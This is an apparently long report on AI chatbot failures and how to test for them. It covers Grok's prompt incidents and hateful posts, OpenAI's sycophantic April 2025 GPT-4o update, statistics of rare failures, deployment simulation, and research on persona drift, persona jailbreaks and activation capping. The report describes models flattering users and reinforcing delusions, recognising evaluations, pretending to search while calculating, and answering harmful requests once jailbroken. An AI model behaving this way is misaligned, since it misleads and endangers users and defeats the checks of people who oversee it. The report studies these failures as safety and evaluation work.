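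Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, made at about 3:15 that morning, directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

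In a similar incident in February, users noticed a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a new colleague who had come from OpenAI. According to VentureBeat, he wished that the colleague had "asked for confirmation before pushing the change", which implies that the company's software did not require confirmation. Fortune (2025) reports that Babuschkin told critics the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompt and xAI had reverted the change once they objected.

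By July, xAI had had about eight weeks to keep its promises. It had published its system prompts, which few other major AI companies did, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. But Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people, which xAI blamed for the July posts, appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Staff copied new prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended updating the published copy automatically whenever xAI deployed a change. The monitoring team, if it existed by then, did not get the bot switched off overnight.

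In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, American lawmakers asked xAI what checks it had introduced after May and whether its evaluations before the July release had shown any sign of the behavior that followed.

### Asked for its own opinion, Grok looked up Musk's

Within days of Grok 4's release, users found that it sometimes consulted Musk's posts before giving an opinion. Willison asked it "Who do you support" in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and told it to answer in one word. The notes it wrote before answering included the statement that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It then searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the same conflict, he found that 54 of 64 citations referred to Musk's views, according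 to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). Other users saw it search for Musk's posts on abortion and immigration.

A model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable record of how it reached an answer. The searches are better evidence, because the system ran them and Willison could see which pages and posts they returned.

He also got Grok to repeat its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison's best guess was that the model connected the facts that it was Grok, that xAI had built it, and that Musk owned xAI. When he replaced "who do you" with "who should one", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides, which supports his guess. But he tried each wording only once, and another user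 who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine".

On 15 July, xAI confirmed most of this guess. When asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion, but that as Grok 4 it could look for what xAI or Musk had said and "align itself with the company". A related fault appeared when users asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler".

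xAI added a line to the prompt requiring that Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another addition told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. The first line forbids borrowing Musk's opinions, but it can't give the model an opinion of its own, and whatever the model absorbed about Musk in training stays there.

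If xAI's account is right, Grok spoke for a real person although nobody had told it to. It wasn't an AI clone, since it didn't claim to be Musk, and a user who did not open the reasoning would have taken his view for Grok's. An actual clone could instead attribute someone else's view to the person it speaks for. If the councillor's archive contained nothing about a war abroad and her clone could search the web, it might find her party leader's position and present it as hers. The operator would not find the cause by rereading the prompt, because no line in it would be wrong.

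### Controlling changes to a prompt

| What went wrong | Would a second person's approval have stopped it? | Could outsiders read the line? | A test that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, sources critical of Musk and Trump ignored | Probably | Yes, and they found it | Ask who spreads misinformation on X |
| 14 May, "white genocide" | Yes, if nobody could bypass the check | xAI began publishing prompts only afterwards | Ask about almost anything else |
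| 7 July, retired instructions | Only if the reviewer saw the complete prompt | No, it was missing from GitHub | Reply in hostile threads |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's views | No | There was no such line | Ask for its opinion and read its searches |

Requiring two people to approve each change to the prompt takes little effort and would probably have prevented the February incident. But the July update changed code that assembled the prompt, so a rule protecting only the file with the main instructions might not have applied. An operator would do better to record the complete text that reaches the model and have software raise an alarm when its fixed part differs from the approved version. That alarm could have gone off within minutes of the 11 pm update, without anyone first having to recognise a hateful post.

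Approval also depends on the reviewer foreseeing what a line will do, which is difficult when the line is an innocuous instruction about tone. The remedy is to test after every change, in conditions like those the chatbot works in. A tester who put polite questions to the private version of Grok on 8 July would probably have found nothing wrong. If the retired instructions made 1 in 100 of Grok's replies in hostile threads hateful (an invented figure), an automatic test with 300 such replies would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one hateful reply, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. xAI had good reason to run tests of this kind, because in 2016 users of the same site, then called Twitter, had baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler in less than a day.

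xAI could stop the public bot without stopping the private one, but after noticing the posts it took hours to decide to do so. It could have avoided that delay by agreeing in advance that if the bot praised Hitler, it would be suspended first and investigated afterwards. The same rule would suit a clone, because a few hours of silence would harm the person it represents far less than a few more hours of abuse in her name.

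Published prompts let outsiders find faults that the operator has missed or would rather not discuss, but prompts are only one way to steer a chatbot. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be fine-tuning the model or adjusting its output probabilities. When someone asked for openness about those methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

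### Grok and its regulators since

Turkey was the quickest to act, with prosecutors opening an investigation and a court restricting access to some of Grok's posts within days of it insulting President Erdoğan. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, which can fine large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. On 19 September 2025, the Commission asked X for information about Grok, including the antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online.

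A larger scandal then overtook the inquiry. From 31 December 2025, users had Grok alter photographs of real women and children to undress them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. X restricted the feature on 8 January 2026. On 26 January, the European Commission announced a formal investigation in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The announcement focuses on illegal content such as the sexual images, but a spokesman also mentioned antisemitic content when he explained the decision, according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*.

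The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). The fine did not concern anything Grok wrote, but the decision names Musk personally as well as the holding company above X, so the Commission may well treat whoever controls Grok as answerable for it. In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's proposals for remedying breaches that led to the fine (Boursorama, 2026, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*).

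The Grok investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Suzanne Vergnolle described her study of it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). She found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which mentioned Grok. According to internal documents reported by the Washington Post, which she also cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Such a small team would help explain why the monitoring and review that xAI promised in May did not prevent the July posts.

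The Commission is considering whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform. In that assessment, X could have identified the risk that a chatbot that reads and answers hostile threads may repeat their content. The assessment could hardly have covered the failure of 7 July, however, because that began with a late-night update to a chatbot already in service.

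## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests and was withdrawn

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update far more thoroughly than xAI seems to have tested the change that made Grok misbehave, but the public still had to point out the fault. OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday, because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to put pleasing its user ahead of the truth or the user's interests. A clone built on such a model could have flattered voters in the councillor's voice, though GPT-4o itself was not imitating anyone.

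### Five checks and their results

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed updates at the time. In offline evaluations, staff give the new version fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding, and grade its answers without involving users. Every version can get the same questions, so the scores are easy to compare. But the evaluations cover only faults for which someone has written questions and a marking scheme.

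Experts also spend time talking with the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". They can notice faults that nobody has written a test for, but their findings are easier to overrule because they are impressions rather than numbers.

Safety evaluations can block a launch. Most check whether a malicious user can get harmful help from the model, and others check its answers on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI was also extending its tests for deception and hallucination (stating made-up information with confidence), but it used these mainly to track progress, so a bad score would not necessarily have stopped a release.

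OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most capable new models and for risky new products. GPT-4o was almost a year old, so the April update may not have qualified for it.

Once a version looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. It then compares how often each group votes thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which replies people prefer side by side, and how much they use the product.

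| Check | What OpenAI reported about the April update |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including those on behaviour; none measured sycophancy |
| Expert spot checks | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | No result published |
| Red teaming | No result published, and possibly none carried out |
| A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |

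Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reconstruct the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and put the few that scored best for intelligence and safety into the A/B test. Users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

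In OpenAI's own, milder account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the staff discussed sycophancy among themselves but never raised it as a formal objection. In both, OpenAI released HH because the users who had tried it liked it. The company has since called this the wrong decision.

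The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the A/B test overrule the experts (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). He is probably right, because the favourable results were not evidence against the experts' judgement. The offline evaluations did not measure flattery, and the A/B test measured something that flattery improves. The experts' spot checks were the only test that could have counted against the update for flattering people, and their results did count against it.

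OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

### How votes taught the model to flatter

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by training it further. It first trains the model on examples of ideal replies, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Each signal has a weight in the total. With two signals, one from users' votes and one from the developer's main measure of quality, the sum might look like this:

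total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × vote score

In an invented example, a voter tells the councillor's clone that closing the library proves the council is corrupt. A sober reply gives him the budget figures, while a flattering one congratulates him on seeing through the lies. The sober reply has a main score of 0.8 and a vote score of 0.5, and the flattering reply has 0.5 and 0.9. If votes have a weight of 0.2, the sober reply has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.58.

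If three separate changes each raise the weight of votes by 0.1, an engineer who tests any one of them alone will find that the sober reply still wins, by 0.71 to 0.62. With all three, the weight is 0.5 and the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. No single change is enough to cause the reversal, so testing each one separately would miss it.

OpenAI believes that something similar happened in April. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes meant to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish the weights or an experiment that removed one change at a time, like the one xAI says it ran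 on Grok's instructions, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This helps explain why the model endorsed impulses as well as praising people. Someone who is told that his plan to quit his job is brave may give a thumbs-up at once, but if he regrets quitting two months later, his feedback won't show it. The training therefore rewarded encouragement without accounting for later harm, which can make a model flatter people even if it has no aim of its own.

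### Five days from rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it started rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults, so some users probably had the update until Tuesday.

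The prompt change was faster than the rollback but could not replace it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does. xAI could stop Grok from replying on X, but stopping ChatGPT would have cut off 500 million weekly users.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But OpenAI did not want to lose GG's improvements over earlier versions in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback brings back the older version's faults, so an operator needs to test that version for the newly discovered fault before relying on it.

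The New York Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update was live for less than a week, so it cannot account for most of these cases, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it. Still, GG or closely related models remained available for much longer, and some of these people had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day.

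### Which promises OpenAI kept

On 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch even if the metrics looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to spot checks, offer some updates first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

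The sycophancy tests appeared within months. The GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model a score of 0.052, a fall of 64%. In early A/B tests with real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model trained this way may learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more honest. The live results make this less likely, unless OpenAI measured them with a grader that missed the same kinds of sycophancy.

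By July 2026, the contents page of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* had no section on sycophancy. It did list tests for related problems, including a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* had introduced in October 2025. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the score, but outsiders can no longer use these cards to compare sycophancy scores between models.

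OpenAI has also announced some small changes. When it made GPT-5 warmer, it gave examples of the new phrases and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer quoted the announcement and complained that "Great question!" was appearing in replies where it had not been before. The developer was about to launch a product built on GPT-5 and wanted to know whether the change applied only to ChatGPT or also to the version that companies rent. An operator of a clone has the same interest in such notices. In August 2026, OpenAI went further and issued a safety card, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, for an update to a model already in ChatGPT. The card included OpenAI's first dedicated tests for users under 18.

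It is harder to tell whether a bad personality can now block a launch. *GPT-Live*, OpenAI's card for a July 2026 voice model, reports a score of 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the model's predecessor (higher is better). The lower score apparently did not stop the release. OpenAI may have accepted it because other results improved, with the self-harm score rising from 0.89 to 0.96, but emotional reliance is a problem similar to the one in April 2025.

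The commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. One of the measures that had favoured HH was whether people returned each day.

### What a clean test can prove

The April fault was common, but the automated tests did not check for it, so more tests of the same kind would not have caught it. Testers who know exactly what to look for may still miss a rare fault if they run too few conversations.

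The calculation for GOV.UK Chat's 508 failed jailbreaks works for any number n of independent clean tests. The upper limit on the failure rate p is the value at which the chance of n clean results falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. The table shows the results for a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
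|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be much lower or even zero. But they assume that the tester recognises every failure. If graders detect only a share s of the failures, the limit rises to 3/(n × s), so it doubles when they miss half. If no grader looks for flattery, s is zero for that failure, and no number of clean tests can put a limit on its rate.

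The number of different questions also matters. A company that asks 100 questions 30 times each gets 3,000 replies, but if the danger lies in unusual questions, it has tested only 100 questions. The upper limit on the share of dangerous questions is then about 3%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 different questions would give.

Asking each question only once is also misleading. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small, freely available models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For the best of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

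Drawing 10,000 replies to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful replies common, draw replies from the copy, and then correct for the alteration:

estimated risk = average of (probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered copy), counting harmless replies as zero

If half the copy's replies are harmful and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the real model, the estimated risk is 1 in 10,000. The method can estimate risks of about that size from 500 replies. It needs the model's internal workings and exact probabilities, which the councillor's company would not have if it rented a closed model.

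In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the risk from questions that nobody has asked yet. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad reply, even if it has not done so, and plot the ten riskiest on a scale where the extremes should form a straight line. They then extend the line to larger numbers of questions. From 900 questions they forecast the risk of the worst one among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but a pass-or-fail result would have given no forecast. The method assumes that the 900 questions come from the same population as the 90,000.

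### Why real users are not like tests

That assumption often fails. A tester may ask a question once, whereas a lonely user may return every night for months. The chatbot's memory carries earlier conversations into later ones. Users also phrase things in ways no tester thought of. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

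An average can also hide the users at greatest risk. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, the equivalent of 560,000 people. A random test group of 1,000 users would have about an even chance of including no one with these signs. If it did include one such person, they might well give a thumbs-up, and even a thumbs-down would hardly affect the average.

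Models can also recognise tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or an evaluation. It classed almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good results may be weak evidence of how it behaves with the public.

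In a note of 9 September 2026 in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI accepts that an "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Simulated users and replayed conversations

Automated audits, such as those run with Anthropic's Petri, simulate long conversations. One model plays the user and adapts to each reply from the model under test, and a grader, usually another model, scores the exchange. An auditor can run thousands of these conversations overnight, including ones in which the simulated user becomes steadily more attached or deluded.

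OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card reports tests with simulated users who were realistic but deliberately difficult. In the mental health tests, 1.5% of GPT-5.4's messages broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 18% of GPT-5.5's and 0.9% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new models. The figures suggest that a newer model can be much worse than the one before it. However, OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If many of those cases came from GPT-5.5's mistakes, the tests would overstate both its failure rate and GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement.

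Results also depend on where a model is tested. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of conversations over many turns, found large differences between models reached through the API (the connection companies use to rent a model) and the same company's public chat interface. Automated tests generally use the API. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, but its levels of both were still substantial. Conversations with nearly the same average score could also develop very differently from turn to turn. This is a reason to test the councillor's clone as a finished product on her website, with its prompt, filters and memory, and to read how its conversations develop as well as checking the final score.

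A simulated user still behaves as a model predicts a person would. OpenAI's newer method, deployment simulation, instead takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Graders count the bad replies to forecast how common they will be after release. OpenAI can then check the forecast by applying the same graders to real traffic.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult questions. The method's typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000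 might be predicted as 15 or about 7.

For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than a simple guess that nothing would change. It also forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, the model would use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The actual figure was 35.2. The researchers traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and they think engineers can reduce those differences.

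If OpenAI had replayed old conversations through HH and graded the replies for flattery, it would probably have seen the increase before the release, because the fault was common. The method is much less useful for rare faults. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which could still mean five failures a day at a million messages a day. The method also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a person would have responded to the flattery or what the model would have written next.

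The sample leaves out companies' API conversations with the model, which would include most clones. Clone operators can imitate the method, though. Mark Sewards had read every transcript of AI Mark, so Neural Voice could have replayed the constituents' questions through each new version and compared the answers before releasing it.

### Staged release, monitoring and privacy

A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault that the tests missed. If a chatbot has a million conversations a day and a fault appears in one in 1,000, sending only 1% of the traffic to the new version cuts the failures from 1,000 a day to ten. But this helps only if someone recognises those ten. The A/B test of HH was in effect a small staged release, and OpenAI took the result as a reason to go ahead.

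In 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, at the request of the United States government, and continued testing before the wider release. OpenAI was treating the models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, so this preview might catch dangerous technical abilities. It would be less likely to catch flattery of lonely people, since the partners were probably not using the model for companionship.

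Monitoring of live conversations continues after a release, but in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not psychological distress. In March, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The company therefore had a warning before the April update, but no system for finding out how many such users there were.

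OpenAI now searches conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents. With GPT-5.6, it also scans certain conversations as they happen, blocks unsafe replies, and uses software to look for harmful patterns across several conversations. This software could detect gradual harm that a filter checking one reply at a time would miss.

The drawback is that a person or program reads what people thought was private. Suppose software correctly flags 90% of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If 0.07% of a million users show such signs, it flags 630 of them and 9,993 others. Staff who check every alert would read the conversations of about 16 people without these signs for each person who had them. The error rates are invented, but the imbalance arises in the same way as with a strict filter on AI Mark.

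Deployment simulation reduces the intrusion. OpenAI uses only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, removes identifying details automatically, and reports only totals. It also excludes temporary chats, but people probably choose those for some of their most sensitive questions, so the exclusion removes conversations that a tester would most want to examine. Removing names automatically doesn't fully protect people either, particularly when they talk to a councillor's clone. A voter who describes her illness, her street and her dispute with a neighbour may be easy to recognise without her name.

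Outside auditors usually have no access to such logs, so OpenAI's researchers tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough to be useful, and auditors can use this method without a company handing over its users' conversations.

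### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, and people can use them to learn from other companies' failures. The OECD's database builds its entries from news articles and uses software to summarise and label them. The resulting entries can be misleading, as the one on CarynAI is.

The OECD lists the case under 24 June 2024, the day Henrickson and Carlon published their article. Other outlets repeated the story over the next three days. Marjorie's clone had turned sexual in May 2023, and she had ended the later version in early 2024. Anyone who used the database to count incidents by month would place the failure more than a year too late, and might conclude that clones had become more dangerous in the summer of 2024.

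The entry lists 12 articles, but four have essentially the same headline because they reproduce Henrickson and Carlon's piece. A reader who treats each article as separate confirmation would count one source several times. According to one copy's headline, the clone had offered sexual experiences without Marjorie's knowledge. The software misinterpreted this to mean that somebody had developed the clone without her knowledge.

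An editor can fairly easily correct dates and duplicates by recording when an event happened separately from when the press reported it, and by grouping articles that depend on the same source. It is much harder to correct for failures that never reach a newspaper, such as polite errors that the user doesn't notice. Like the journalists' tests of Meta's bots, the entries can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They are more useful as a list of things to test for, because an operator who reads about a fault elsewhere can test her own chatbot for it before release.

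## Experiments on why a chatbot's character shifts during a conversation

Incident reports, votes and transcripts record only what a chatbot wrote, so some researchers have looked inside the model for the causes of persona drift, in which a model gradually leaves its assigned character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) tracked the helpful assistant that developers train a model to play by default. The model stayed in character while users asked for help with code, but drifted when they confided in it or pressed it about its own nature.

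### A direction inside the model

A language model turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which each layer revises. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in that space that leads from other characters towards the assistant.

They used three models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they drew up 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. In every role, each model answered 240 questions under all five prompts, which makes 1,200 answers per role. A grading model discarded the answers that did not play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They then did the same for the model as its ordinary self, and subtracted:

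Assistant Axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the fully played roles

They project a reply's activations onto the axis by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. The higher the result, the closer the reply is to the assistant and the further it is from the other characters.

The subtraction would have produced some direction whatever the data looked like, so the result needs a check. A separate analysis searched for the direction along which the roles differ most and found one that points roughly the same way. Reviewers and consultants were at one end, bards and ghosts were at the other, and the default assistant was close to the reviewers' end.

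Steering gives stronger evidence, because it shows that the axis affects what the model writes. The researchers added a multiple of the axis to the activations as the model generated a reply. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally gave its real name and developer. When they steered it away from the assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it played a coder who prayed to "the god of the code".

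### Which conversations cause drift

The drift experiments used simulated users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each kind, the researchers invented five users and had a model generate 20 topics per user. A second model then played the user for up to 15 turns. The model under test had no system prompt.

All three models stayed within the assistant's range in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The pattern was the same whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user, so it probably wasn't caused by the peculiarities of one simulator. Human users might behave differently, and Lu and colleagues say a study with them would help to confirm the drift.

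A reply's position on the axis appears to depend mostly on what the user has just written, and much less on where the model was before. The user's latest message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A conversation can still drift steadily, because each reply influences what the user writes next.

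Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the assistant character. The models moved away from it when users demanded that they reflect on their own workings, asked for a particular author's voice or disclosed distress.

A model that has drifted out of the assistant character can also return to it. In one test, a user told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and it readily answered unethical requests. After the user asked several ordinary how-to questions, Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range. It then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the attempts.

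### Whether drift makes replies harmful

To find out, Lu and colleagues prepared 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played one of the 275 roles and answered a harmless question. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and counted the harmful replies. The model tended to give more harmful replies when the opening had moved it further from the assistant character, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52.

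The two measures share about 15% to 27% of their variation, which is the square of their correlation. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Harmful replies were very rare near the assistant's end of the axis. A low position on the axis is therefore a reasonable warning, but it doesn't show that a reply is harmful.

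The experiment assigned each role in a single step, so it can't show that slow drift has the same effect. The evidence for that comes from a few long conversations. In one, a simulated user became convinced that he was uncovering a theory of AI sentience and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In both cases the activations had drifted away from the assistant persona, but the users' messages had also become more extreme, and either change could explain the replies. To test whether the drift mattered, the researchers replayed the same messages while keeping the activations from drifting.

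### Activation capping

They call this method activation capping. It leaves the model's training alone and corrects its activations as it writes:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

In this formula, h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, h·v is the projection, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is zero, so h does not change. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to h to raise the projection to τ.

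Suppose a model had only two activations, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. A reply about a spreadsheet might have h = (5, 5). Its projection onto v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is above τ, so the formula leaves h unchanged. A reply to a lonely user might have h = (1, 3), with a projection of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. That is 2 below τ, so the formula adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and h becomes (2.2, 4.6), which has a projection of 5. The part of h at right angles to v stays the same.

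Lu and colleagues set τ near the assistant's typical position and capped activations in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Across 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a jailbreak that assigns the model a persona willing to answer it, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. On tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, the capped models did about as well as before, and some scores rose slightly. In the replayed conversations, the capped models gave measured answers about AI consciousness and encouraged lonely users to seek out other people. Since the users' messages had not changed, the activations must have contributed to the original replies.

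Without capping, these jailbreaks worked in 65% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Even with a 60% reduction, a jailbreak that had worked 80 times in 100 would still work about 32 times. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold that did best on these same tests, so capping might help less against new jailbreaks.

If the councillor's company rented a closed model, only the developer could apply capping. Lu and colleagues leave its use in commercial services as an open problem. None of the three models they tested was a leading one, and they ran all three without the step-by-step reasoning that many newer models use.

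### Conversations without a human

When a person and a chatbot influence each other, it is hard to tell how much of the drift comes from the model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, removed the person by having seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes against copies of themselves and sometimes against each other.

Ko and Geiping were looking for attractor states, which are patterns that conversations settle into whatever the topic. They recount an example that Anthropic had reported, in which more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

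Ko and Geiping converted the text of each reply into 384 numbers, rather than reading activations, and subtracted the average for its topic. When copies of a model debated each other, the replies from all the models started in much the same region and ended in separate ones. This also happened when neither copy had to argue a side, so the debating roles were not the cause.

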